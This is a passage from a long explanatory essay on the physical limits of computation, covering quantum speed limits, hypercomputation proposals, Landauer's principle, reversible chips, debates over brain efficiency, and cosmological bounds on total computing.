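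The theorems themselves are well supported. *Quantum Speed Limits For Open System Dynamics* (2025) reports that experiments have confirmed the basic speed limits. Theorists continue to extend them. *How fast can a quantum gate be* (2026) concerns exact limits for individual gates, and *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (2026) applies the limit based on average energy to changes in measurable quantities. But a minimum time for a single gate would not by itself settle the dispute, because the gates in Jordan's machine don't act one at a time.

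### Could unknown physics lift the limits?

Physics is unfinished, and earlier discoveries have changed what people thought computers could do. Researchers learned only in the 1990s that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. However, a new theory would refute Premise 1 only if it allowed a finite system to perform unlimited computation, not if it merely raised Lloyd's figure.

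Some theorists have proposed computers that perform their first step in one second, the second in half a second, the third in a quarter, and so on. After two seconds, such a computer would have completed infinitely many steps. It could then solve Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no ordinary computer can solve in general, however fast it is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that fewer than 150 halvings bring the step down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Most physicists consider shorter times meaningless. Confining anything to the distance light travels in that time would take so much energy that a black hole would form. Aaronson found that most of the papers he read on such machines did not discuss quantum effects.

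General relativity seems to offer another route. David Malament and Mark Hogarth constructed spacetimes in which a computer could run forever while an observer on a different path saw its whole infinite history within a finite time. These spacetimes may need singularities, points where the theory stops making predictions. Aaronson regards this as a minor problem, since singularities may form in nature. He again objects instead that the theory breaks down at the Planck scale.

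Hogarth argued that critics who reject a hypothetical machine because it does not fit into our universe must also reject Turing's, which needs unlimited time and memory. Aaronson replies that one can translate results about Turing machines into statements about finite ones. For example, mathematicians have proved that instances of size 610 of one problem in logic require circuits with at least 10^125 gates. But it's unclear what a theorem about infinitely many steps would imply for any machine that someone could build.

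Time travel would give more limited powers. A closed timelike curve is a path through space and time that leads back to its own past. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that data sent round such a loop must come back in the same overall state. Aaronson describes a program that uses this rule to solve a puzzle. It checks a candidate answer, keeps it if it is correct, and otherwise moves on to the next one. If a correct answer exists, only correct answers can go round the loop consistently, so the user receives one after a single check.

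Time travel would remove this computer's limit on time but not its limit on memory. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), it could solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with unlimited time but only an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A quantum version could do no more. Aaronson adds that time travel would also permit faster-than-light signals and violations of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

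A small change to quantum mechanics could also greatly increase what computers can do. The theory's equations are linear, which prevents a quantum computer from simply amplifying one correct answer among a vast number of wrong ones. Daniel Abrams and Lloyd showed that a nonlinear term would allow this, and that a computer could then efficiently solve NP-complete problems, whose answers are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Aaronson doubts that the method would work in practice, because it might amplify errors too.

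Experiments have not yet ruled out one source of nonlinearity. In *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems*, Fox, Karamchedu and Mygdalas (2026) suppose that matter obeys quantum mechanics but gravity is fundamentally classical. A heavy qubit's own gravity would then make its behaviour nonlinear, which would in principle be enough to solve NP-complete problems efficiently. They take this as evidence that gravity is not classical, because they accept the principle that no physical process can solve these problems efficiently. Aaronson had suggested that this principle might one day have the status of the second law of thermodynamics. It may well be true, but anyone who uses it to reject new physics has assumed a limit on computing and can't then use the result to support one.

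Aaronson considers it too early to say what a computer based on quantum gravity could do, because many of the candidate theories have no clear notion of one event following another, and a computation needs an input that comes before its output. Michael Freedman and colleagues found that, in a simplified theory with only two dimensions of space, such a computer would be equivalent to an ordinary quantum computer. But John Preskill has pointed out that M-theory, a version of string theory, might allow operations that would take an ordinary quantum computer exponentially long.

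| Part of the bound | Basis | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to reach a distinguishable state | Quantum mechanics | Proved for fixed energy levels, and experiments agree |
| One such change for every operation | Assumption about how computers work | Jordan's design is a counterexample |
| No signal faster than light | Relativity | Very well tested |
| About 2 × 10^31 bits for a kilogram in a litre | Thermodynamics and known particles | Good, and new particle types would add little |
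| Bekenstein bound and limit from surface area | Thermodynamics of black holes | Theoretical arguments, no direct test |
| Computing with a black hole | Information escaping as the hole evaporates | Conjecture |

The well-supported parts of this table are enough to derive a finite limit for known kinds of matter. Deriving a limit for every possible kind of matter requires a maximum density of information, and the general argument for that maximum comes from the theory of black holes. Premise 1 is therefore very likely true, but the exact limit is much less certain than Lloyd's five significant figures imply.

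### What a kilogram of atoms could do

Lloyd's estimate of 10^40 operations per second for ordinary matter does not depend on the most extreme physics. The natural electromagnetic interactions between nuclei and electrons would serve as the logic gates.

This figure is nearly eleven orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop's because the machine leaves almost all of its energy unused. It stores one bit on each of its 10^25 nuclei and uses about one electronvolt per bit, so it computes with 1.6 million joules in total. That is less than half the chemical energy in a kilogram of TNT, and roughly one part in 56 billion of the machine's mass-energy. Even under Jordan's rule about distance and signal speed, the same atoms could perform only a few hundred times more operations.

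Better gates would not close the gap. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) estimated the energies of gates on an IBM quantum processor from their timing, and the results suggest that these gates already approach the speed limit for the energy they use. A computer made of atoms could perform many more operations per second by using far more of its atoms as bits, but going well beyond 10^40 would require much more energy per bit than chemical bonds can withstand. Even 10^40 is optimistic, because nobody has shown how to make every atom in a solid compute at the full rate.

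### Controlling a billion-degree plasma

Besides energy, the ultimate laptop needs complete control over its state and protection from every outside disturbance. Lloyd assumes that its operator can provide both, but he concedes that this is impossible in current practice. Designers of quantum computers work at low energies and temperatures because they can control the parts under those conditions.

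At the laptop's temperature, a typical particle of light has an energy of more than 50,000 electronvolts, enough to break any chemical bond, so the machine could not have walls, wires or gates made of atoms. The radiation would press outwards with about 3 × 10^19 pascals, roughly a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. Light at these energies also passes through other light almost undisturbed, so the designer would need another way to make the bits interact at the right moments.

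Without a container, the radiation would escape in about 3 × 10^-10 seconds. In that time the laptop could perform at most about 2 × 10^41 operations. A kilogram of atoms running at 10^40 operations per second would match this total in about 20 seconds, and could keep running if it could be kept cool.

Lloyd gives collisions between heavy atomic nuclei in the accelerator at Brookhaven as an example of computing under extreme conditions. He estimates that a collision lasts about 10^-25 seconds and performs some 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits. An experimenter could "program" it by choosing the initial motions and internal states of the nuclei. But each bit changes only about once during the collision, and the experimenter can't intervene before it ends. Lloyd expects physicists to use such a computation to learn about nuclear collisions rather than to run ordinary software such as a word processor.

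He also warns against dismissing physical limits as unattainable, since small quantum computers already reach the limit for a single gate. But the matter in those machines stays intact, so they provide little evidence that anyone could control a kilogram of matter after turning it into radiation.

### Programming a black hole

A black hole would solve the container problem, because gravity holds it together. To program one, an engineer would encode the input in the state of the matter that forms the hole, and perhaps also of matter that falls in later. The output would emerge in the Hawking radiation as the hole evaporates, if evaporation preserves information. Reilly and Lloyd give two reasons why this may be intractable even if the physics allows it.

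One is the accumulation of errors. Let M be the black hole's mass and m the Planck mass, about 2 × 10^-8 kilograms. Leaving aside numerical factors, the hole performs (M/m)⁴ operations in its lifetime but can store only (M/m)² bits. Every error adds entropy, which the hole has to store or get rid of. If a fraction ε of the operations go wrong, the errors produce at least ε(M/m)⁴ bits of entropy, which exceeds the hole's capacity unless ε is below about (m/M)².

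For a one-kilogram black hole, this means fewer than about 5 errors in 10^16 operations. A hole ten times as heavy would need an error rate a hundred times lower. A hole must have a mass of 1,800 tonnes to survive for one second, and at that mass the tolerable rate is about 1 error in 10^28 operations.

Reading the answer may be just as difficult. During the first half of the hole's life, the radiation looks completely random. After that, a suitable measurement on all the radiation emitted so far could in principle extract the result, but only if the observer fully understood the hole's internal dynamics. A black hole also mixes its information extremely fast, with every part interacting with every other, and Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine how anyone would program such a system. They cite work by Daniel Harlow, Patrick Hayden and Aaronson suggesting that this mixing acts like encryption,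 so unscrambling the radiation would require an enormous computation. If that computation is larger than the one the hole performed, using the hole would save no work.

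## Heat, erasure and error correction

A kilogram of atoms performing 10^40 operations per second could keep running only if it shed its waste heat. The amount of heat depends mainly on how much information the machine erases. For a civilisation with limited energy, heat is a much tighter constraint than speed or memory.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Under the laws of motion, two isolated systems that start in different microscopic states stay in different states, so in principle one could always work backwards from the final state to the initial one. Erasing a bit seems to break this rule, because it leaves the bit at 0 whether it started as 0 or 1.

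Suppose the bit's surroundings can be in any of W microscopic arrangements. Since the bit can be 0 or 1, the whole system has 2W possible states. After the erasure the bit is always 0, but there must still be 2W different states, so the surroundings must now have 2W possible arrangements. Their entropy has grown from k ln W to k ln 2W, an increase of k ln 2. At temperature T, this means that they have taken in at least kT ln 2 of heat. Rolf Landauer published this result in 1961, and it is now known as Landauer's principle. At 300 K, slightly above room temperature, the minimum is

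1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier suggested that every logical operation must release about this much heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information have to. NOT loses nothing, because one can recover the input from the output. AND gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which of the three went in. If all four inputs are equally likely, two bits go in and only 0.81 bits come out, and losing the other 1.19 bits releases at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat at 300 K. Lloyd adds that the heat is required only if the information escapes into something nobody keeps track of, such as the motion of molecules, and not if the computer moves it to another part of its memory.

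### Computing without erasure

The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information, because it passes on both inputs along with the answer. But a long computation made of such gates accumulates unwanted bits, which Landauer thought would fill the memory and make the approach useless.

In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to clear the leftover bits. The computer runs the program forwards and keeps all of these bits. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which loses no information, and runs the program backwards. Works in Progress compares this to a hiker who retraces their steps and removes every trace of the trip. At the end the machine holds the original input and the answer, and the rest of its memory is blank again. Reusing the space that holds the answer requires erasing it, but the energy this takes depends on the length of the answer and not on the number of steps it took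 to find it.

Running backwards doubles the number of steps. It also requires enough memory to hold the leftovers from the entire program, unless the machine works in stages. Suppose it stores a checkpoint after stage one, runs stage two from there, and then reverses stage one to clear the checkpoint. It has run three stages to advance by two. If it treats each pair of stages as one larger stage and repeats the process, it can advance by four stages in nine runs, and by 1,024 stages in 59,049. Advancing 1,024 stages this way never requires more than 11 checkpoints at a time, but it takes about 58 times as much work as on an ordinary computer. Reilly and Lloyd describe the extra memory as a constant factor, which seems too simple, since in this scheme each doubling of the program's length adds another checkpoint.

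A reversible computer must also run slowly to stay cool. An ordinary chip represents a bit by the voltage on a tiny capacitor. Switching a capacitance C abruptly to a voltage V turns ½CV² of energy into heat. In adiabatic operation, the voltage instead rises steadily over a time τ much longer than the circuit's natural charging time RC, and the heat is only about (RC/τ)CV². Taking ten times as long therefore cuts the heat tenfold.

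The same trade-off applies well beyond electronics. In *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, Earley (2022) proves that in any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings, the heat per operation is at least proportional to the speed. She also describes a chemical computer that reaches this limit. Each step turns a "plus" molecule into a "minus" molecule, and the reverse reaction undoes the step. With equal numbers of both, the computation moves back and forth with no net progress. A small surplus of plus molecules makes it drift forwards, and halving the surplus halves both the speed and the heat per step.

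Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a machine that would compute without giving off this heat. Perfectly elastic billiard balls would move over a frictionless table, and their collisions would carry out the logic. Bennett calculated that even the changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions.

Earley finds that a quantum computer cannot avoid the heat even by checking for errors so often that they hardly have time to develop, because the Margolus–Levitin theorem also limits how often it can check. Her proof does not cover a perfectly isolated machine. For one model of an isolated device, other researchers found that the heat falls exponentially as the device slows down, rather than just in proportion to its speed. But a computer that never exchanges anything with its surroundings cannot get rid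 of its errors.

### Errors bring the heat back

An error is an unwanted random bit. To correct it, the computer must find out which bit flipped, and the record of that is random too. The computer can either store the record, which uses up blank memory, or erase it, which releases heat by Landauer's principle. Reversible logic cannot help, because the information came from outside the program, so running the program backwards won't remove it.

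Reilly and Lloyd calculate how fast these records accumulate. If each operation goes wrong with a small probability ε, it produces about ε log2(1/ε) bits of entropy. With one error per 10^10 operations, this is roughly 33 bits per 10^10 operations, and nearly all of them record which operation failed. The computer therefore needs a continuing supply of fresh bits in a known state, in proportion to the number of operations, however small ε is.

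This differs from the usual theory of computation, in which a computer can reuse its memory indefinitely, so a program with a trillion steps may need no more memory than one with a thousand. If Reilly and Lloyd are right, the longer program still uses up a billion times as many low-entropy bits correcting errors. A computer with a finite stock of these bits, and no way to make more, can therefore perform only a finite number of operations.

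However, their result doesn't determine how small ε can be. If a bit has to cross an energy barrier E to flip, the probability of an accidental flip is very roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. At 300 K, raising the barrier from one electronvolt to two lowers this from about 10^-17 to about 10^-34. Higher barriers are less effective against other causes of error, such as cosmic rays. Still, error correction could in principle dissipate many orders of magnitude less energy per operation than Landauer's value for a whole bit.

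### A laptop that outshines the Sun

Lloyd estimated how heat limits error correction in his ultimate laptop by assuming that it removes errors as thermal radiation at its own temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 K. A cube ten centimetres wide could radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. The laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, so it would overheat if more than about one operation in 10^10 produced an error.

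At that error rate, 4.04 × 10^26 watts must flow through the one-kilogram laptop, slightly more than the Sun's total output of about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Supplying this power would use the energy equivalent of 4.5 million tonnes of matter every second. At a lower error rate of one per 10^20 operations, the same formula gives 3 × 10^16 watts, still more than a thousand times what humanity uses. Lloyd concluded that the laptop would have to run below its maximum speed.

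He also derived a more general limit by supposing that every bit in the machine moves outwards at the speed of light. The highest tolerable error rate is then roughly the time a bit takes to flip divided by the time a signal takes to cross the machine. For the ultimate laptop, this again gives about one error in 10^10 operations. A smaller, more serial computer could tolerate more errors per operation, because each error travels a shorter distance to leave the machine.

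The Sun's output also gives a budget for a whole civilisation. If it captured all of this energy and spent it on erasing bits at 300 K, it could erase

3.8 × 10^26 / 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second.

That is about 4,000 times fewer operations than an ultimate laptop performs. So if every operation erased one bit, a civilisation using the entire output of its star could not run even one kilogram of matter at Lloyd's maximum speed.

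The comparison with ordinary matter is more relevant because it doesn't require controlling a plasma. At 10^40 operations per second and one erased bit per operation, a kilogram of atoms would release 2.9 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Sun could power about 13,000 tonnes of such computers. A large asteroid has far more mass, so a civilisation would run out of energy long before it ran out of material.

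Cooling sets an even lower limit on speed. A ten-centimetre cube at 300 K radiates only about 28 watts, which limits it to about 10^22 bit erasures per second. That is 10^18 times fewer than the 10^40 operations per second its atoms could perform. Pumped liquid could remove much more heat than radiation, but nowhere near 10^18 times more. To run at full speed while giving off only 28 watts, the cube could erase at most one bit per 10^18 operations.

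Heat and energy are the first limits on a civilisation that computes with ordinary matter, and the quantum-mechanical speed limit hardly matters. The effective ceiling depends much more on how much information its computers must erase.

Lower temperatures help only partly. Each erasure takes less energy in colder surroundings, which may matter in the far future. But the number of erasures per second that a radiator of a given size can support is proportional to the cube of its temperature, so cold computers need enormous radiators. Even at 300 K, radiating away the Sun's whole output would take a sphere with a radius about 1.7 times that of the Earth's orbit.

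A civilisation that stays on its planet has a much smaller energy budget. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's ability to shed heat will become the main bottleneck for AI within decades. They point out that solar and wind power only redirect heat the Earth receives anyway, whereas fossil and nuclear fuels add to it. Moving data centres into orbit would avoid the problem, but they would need square kilometres of radiators, because heat can leave only as radiation in a vacuum. The physics is sound, but the timing depends on exponential growth continuing. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, less than a five-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so direct heating of the planet is still a more distant limit than the supply of electricity.

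### Large machines and their surfaces

A computer's heat has to leave through its surface, and a large object has little surface area for its volume. If every operation releases a fixed amount of heat, the number of operations per second can grow only with the surface area. Earley (2020) concludes in *Engines of Parsimony* that only an outer shell of a very large irreversible computer could do useful work, and that the interior could at most store data.

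Reversible computers do better because they produce less heat per operation when they run more slowly. Suppose a machine has volume V and surface area A, and all its parts run at speed v. The heat per operation is proportional to v, so the heat produced per second is proportional to Vv². The surface can remove heat at a rate proportional to A, so the maximum v is proportional to √(A/V). Multiplying by V shows that the total number of operations per second grows as √(AV).

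For a sphere of radius R, an irreversible computer's performance therefore grows as R² and a reversible one's as R^(5/2). If computing produced no heat, performance would grow as R³.

| When the radius grows tenfold | Total operations per second | Average speed per unit of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible computer | × 100 | ÷ 10 |
| Reversible computer | × 316 | ÷ 3.2 |
| Computer that releases no heat | × 1,000 | unchanged |

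Michael Frank, who built early reversible circuits at MIT in the 1990s, had found the R^(5/2) rule for such designs. Earley proved that no design operating above absolute zero can scale better. The advantage of reversible machines over irreversible ones grows only with the square root of the radius, but it becomes large for a computer the size of a planet. Gravity becomes significant at still larger sizes, and the two kinds of machine perform equally well when they are about the size of the visible universe.

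The last column of the table matters for intelligence because the parts of a reversible computer have to run more slowly as the machine gets bigger. A civilisation that builds a larger reversible computer can perform more operations in total, but the larger machine solves serial problems more slowly. The civilisation could still keep a small, fast machine for those problems.

### How far today's chips are from the limit

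Reilly and Lloyd estimate that one transistor operation uses 10^-16 joules, which is 35,000 times Landauer's value at 300 K. Earley puts the gap for conventional computers at a factor of about 10^8, probably because the two estimates count different things. A processor that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10^15 floating-point operations per second, round figures for a recent AI chip, uses 10^-12 joules per operation. That's 350 million times Landauer's value, but each floating-point operation involves thousands of transistors and the wires between them.

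Conventional chips cannot close the whole gap to Landauer's limit, because they need strong signals and dissipate the signal's energy each time a bit changes. A signal of 0.02 electronvolts, close to that limit, would be hard to tell from thermal noise. Reliable switching requires around one electronvolt. The transistor in Reilly and Lloyd's estimate uses about 600 times that much.

| | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's value at 300 K |
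|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Reliable signal in a conventional chip | 1.6 × 10^-19 | 56 |
| One operation of a modern transistor | 10^-16 | 35,000 |
| One floating-point operation on an AI chip | 10^-12 | 350 million |

So there may be somewhat less than three orders of magnitude left for transistors in CMOS, the standard chip technology. The writer Jacob Cannell is less optimistic, estimating in *Brain Efficiency* that the graphics chips of 2021 were within two orders of magnitude of the limit for irreversible devices, and probably closer to one, because the wires need energy too. Frank (2021) likewise held in *Reversible Computing* that conventional computing was approaching hard thermodynamic limits. These estimates are rough, and critics have challenged Cannell's treatment of wires. But if they are approximately right, conventional hardware has much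 less room to improve than a comparison with Landauer's value suggests.

Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an adder from 2019 that dissipates 24 kT per junction, or about 35 times Landauer's value at its own temperature. Such circuits work at around 4 K, so each junction dissipates about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules, less than the minimum needed to erase a bit at room temperature. However, even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat from something that cold. Cooling therefore raises the total to at least 10^-19 joules per junction, which is still about a thousand times less than a modern transistor uses.

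Room-temperature reversible chips are at an early stage. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River, which combines reversible logic with a power supply that raises and lowers the voltage gradually and recovers part of the energy. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Vaire had expected a larger saving, and Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* a few months earlier that the company thought its components could halve the electricity for many computations, a claim that nobody had yet verified independently. Earley told eeNews Europe that the engineers had deliberately kept the chip's logic simple and put more effort into the power supply.

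A saving of 30 per cent is about 0.15 orders of magnitude, out of a gap of more than four. Still, the test shows that a chip made by a standard process, with all the necessary parts on board, can recover some of its energy. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to spread, since adiabatic circuits are slow and using more chips to compensate costs money. Earley and Frank both work for Vaire, so they stand to gain if reversible computing succeeds. That doesn't affect Earley's proofs, which anyone can check, but it is a reason for caution about the company's stated belief that Vaire and its competitors will make all computing reversible within 15 years.

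### Is the brain already near the limit?

Biology suggests that efficient computing is possible at ordinary temperatures. Reilly and Lloyd count the making or breaking of a molecular bond in a cell as one operation. Each operation takes about one electronvolt for a strong bond and a tenth of that for a hydrogen bond, or 6 to 60 times Landauer's value. By this count, a human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second on 100 watts. Most of them keep the body alive and have nothing to do with thought, so the count is a poor measure of how efficiently the brain thinks.

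Cannell argued that the brain, too, is within about one order of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit for a device of its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had put the gap at about six orders. The size of the gap affects how far machines could surpass people. A conventional computer that matched the brain's efficiency could become at most about ten times more efficient if Cannell is right, but about a million times more efficient if Yudkowsky is.

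Cannell starts from the electronvolt that a reliable signal needs. He assumes that a synapse, the connection between two neurons, roughly multiplies two 8-bit numbers. It does this in analogue form, by letting charged particles through a membrane, and needs about 100,000 of them to reach that precision. From this he calculates that all the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He estimates about the same for its wiring, by treating a nerve fibre or a metal wire as a chain of tiles a nanometre long, each needing a minimum amount of energy to pass on a bit. Since the brain runs on about 10 watts, he finds little room for improvement.

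*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, rejects each of these steps. A reliable bit needs a strong signal, but the laws of physics allow a machine to recover most of the signal's energy afterwards, so that only kT ln 2 is lost. Multiplication doesn't have to be analogue, and a digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers and then erase them using about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

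Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, criticized the model of wires as chains of tiles. When the voltage at one end of a short on-chip wire rises, it rises along the whole wire. The parts of the wire never hold different bits, so no states merge and Landauer's principle doesn't apply from one tile to the next. Another critic tested the model against a real coaxial cable. By his figures, the cable loses about 0.06 × 10^-15 joules per bit per millimetre, well over a hundred times less than Cannell's lower bound of 10 × 10^-15. Such a thick cable couldn't replace the wires on a chip, but a thermodynamic limit would have to apply to both.

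Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. He doubts that reversible computers will ever be practical at room temperature. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised a prize contest to check the essay, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he had gone from sympathy with Cannell's view to being "much more skeptical", and that the tile model was probably invalid. He said he was judging as a layman, and he still found many of Cannell's points about the design of brains and computers sensible.

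Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the brain with different minimums. If its synapses perform 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second on 10 watts, each operation takes between 60,000 and 600,000 electronvolts. This is one or two orders of magnitude above Cannell's minimum for an analogue synapse, and five or six above the minimum for a digital multiplication that erases nothing except its inputs. The critics are right that thermodynamics allows roughly as much improvement as Yudkowsky claimed. But only computers that recover most of their energy could achieve all of that improvement, and the best room-temperature example so far has saved 30 per cent.

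## How much computing a civilisation could ever reach

A civilisation that has reached the heat limit of one machine can build another. Premise 2 holds only if this expansion must eventually end because matter, energy or time runs out. A single mind reaches a different limit much earlier, because its parts have to exchange signals, which can't travel faster than light.

### How large one mind can be

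*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) examines "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a planet or larger. Like Lloyd, Sandberg measures delay by the ratio of the time a signal takes to cross the computer to the time one step takes. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and a neuron needs about a millisecond per step, so the ratio is about 1. A computer that switches once per picosecond (10^-12 seconds) and sends signals at the speed of light has the same ratio when it is 0.3 millimetres wide. If it is larger, with the same switching time and signal speed, a signal takes more steps to cross it than to cross a brain.

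A person acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and light covers 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. Sandberg therefore estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres across. By the same rule, a mind a million times faster could be at most 30 metres across.

A designer can fit more hardware within a given delay by making it denser, but gravity limits how large it can be. A solid ball of diamond would be crushed by its own gravity if its radius exceeded about 9,760 kilometres, one and a half times the Earth's. Halving the density doubles the greatest possible radius and quadruples the mass, but it also doubles the delay. Matter as dense as a white dwarf star might store 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre, one on each atomic nucleus, though nobody knows whether it could also compute.

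Heat usually limits a computer's size more tightly than gravity does. Suppose a spherical computer produces one watt per cubic metre, less than a thousandth of what a human body produces, and its surface can withstand 1,000 K. Its radius can then be at most 170 kilometres. A larger computer would have to produce less heat per cubic metre, and because erasing information releases heat, it could erase very little.

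One of Sandberg's designs, which he calls "Zeus", is a nearly solid, diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Each of its processors is 0.3 millimetres wide and has links to about a hundred others, only one per cent of them far away. Even so, the long-distance links take up more than 2,000 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer just 1,350 metres thick around a ball of optical connections. About 5 × 10^28 processors fit into that layer. (Sandberg gives 5 × 10^37, which doesn't agree with his own dimensions.)

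Zeus runs at 4 K, so it can radiate only about 10^10 watts into space, as much as a few large power stations generate. This allows 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second, or about 5,000 per processor. Since each processor switches 10^12 times per second, it can erase only one bit every 200 million steps. At 300 K the same sphere could erase 600,000 times as many bits per second, but it would use nearly 50 million times as much power.

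A signal takes 0.03 seconds to travel Zeus's radius, and each processor switches 30 billion times in that time. If a decision needs input from the whole sphere, Zeus can make at most a few dozen such decisions per second. That is not much faster than a person, although far more computation could go into each decision.

Sandberg suggests that a large mind could cope with delay as a brain does. In people, fast low-level systems handle most of perception and movement, and slower high-level ones step in when necessary. A planet-sized mind might have many more such levels, with the highest running very slowly. Whether this would still be one mind or something closer to an organisation is partly a matter of definition.

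At larger scales, it becomes hard to call the system a single mind. Sandberg's "Uranos" is a swarm of solar collectors and computers around a star, at the same distance as the Earth is from the Sun. Messages between its distant parts take 660 seconds on average. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put the delay across a civilisation that fills a supercluster of galaxies at 326 million years.

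| System | Time for a signal | Successive signals per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.001 s | 3 × 10^10 |
| Zeus | 0.03 s | 10^9 |
| Uranos | 660 s | 48,000 |
| Civilisation filling a supercluster | 326 million years | 3 × 10^-9 |

A population of separate minds doesn't have this problem with signal delay. Uranos could erase 7.9 × 10^45 bits per second, about 30 trillion times as many as Zeus, which would be enough to run a huge number of small, fast minds that seldom need to communicate. A civilisation's total computing limits how many minds it can run. With more matter, it could run more minds or a larger one, but signal delay would make the larger mind slower.

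### What the visible universe could have computed so far

The largest possible computer would consist of all the matter in the visible universe. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd calculated how many operations that matter could have performed since the Big Bang. He left out factors near one, so the results are rough.

The calculation extends the one for the ultimate laptop. Light has had a time t to travel, so the visible region has a volume of about c³t³. If the average density of matter is ρ, this region contains the energy ρc² × c³t³. Dividing by ħ turns energy into operations per second, and multiplying by the age t gives the total:

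operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

With ρ at 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and t at 10^10 years, Lloyd arrives at about 10^120 operations. The density of the universe is close to 1/Gt², which simplifies the formula to (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time. The total grows with the square of the age because more matter comes into view as the universe ages. With his round numbers, the two formulas give 2 × 10^119 and 3 × 10^121, so the exponent is uncertain by about one in either direction.

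To estimate memory, Lloyd again imagines turning all the matter into radiation and counts its entropy. This gives 10^90 bits, which is the number of operations to the power of three-quarters. Much more information might be stored in gravity, up to about 10^120 bits if the surface-area limit described earlier applies to the whole visible universe. That equals the number of operations, so each bit could have flipped only about once since the Big Bang, compared with about 10^30 times for each bit in matter. Lloyd warns that the higher figure depends on a quantum theory of gravity that nobody has yet completed.

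Lloyd also estimated, on deliberately generous assumptions, that people had performed at most about 2 × 10^31 operations by then. That is 89 orders of magnitude below his total for the universe, which leaves plenty of room for growth, but no civilisation could use all of it. Most of the matter is billions of light years away, and Lloyd's total includes regions that have never been in contact with each other. The total also covers only the past, so it does not establish whether the future total is finite.

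### How much the future allows

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman assume that the expansion of the universe is accelerating because of a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that doesn't thin out as space grows. Distances then increase exponentially. Anything further away than c/H, where H is the expansion rate, recedes faster than light, so nothing that happens there from now on can ever affect us. This horizon is about 14 billion light years away.

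"Universal Limits on Computation" considers a civilisation that sends out self-replicating machines in all directions at almost the speed of light. The machines convert the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. A machine that travels more than half the distance to the horizon can never get a signal back, so only an eighth of the volume is useful. The paper calculates that the expansion of the universe also stretches the returning radiation, so that on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The civilisation therefore collects one sixty-fourth of the energy of all the matter inside the horizon. This is about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, or the mass-energy of 2 × 10^20 suns.

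The maximum number of bits a civilisation could ever process is this energy divided by the least energy needed to process one bit. By Landauer's principle, that minimum is proportional to the temperature. In a universe with a cosmological constant, the temperature cannot fall to zero because the cosmological horizon, like a black hole, gives off faint radiation, at a temperature of ħH/2πk, or about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. A computer could get colder than that only by using energy for refrigeration. The limit for the whole future is therefore 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

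Krauss and Starkman's limit is about 200 times lower than the entropy of the horizon, which one might expect it to equal. That entropy is proportional to the horizon's area and amounts to about 3 × 10^122 bits. The limit is lower because matter makes up only 30 per cent of the energy inside the horizon, and the rest belongs to empty space and cannot do useful work. Only a sixty-fourth of the matter's energy reaches the civilisation, and 30 per cent of a sixty-fourth is about 1/200.

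The machines could compute where they are and send home only the results instead of energy. That avoids the energy lost to stretching in transit, but each machine has a limited time before it loses contact. One that settles a tenth of the way to the horizon has about 30 billion years. Krauss and Starkman find that this approach processes about a sixth as many bits as computing at home, where there is no time limit on using the stored energy.

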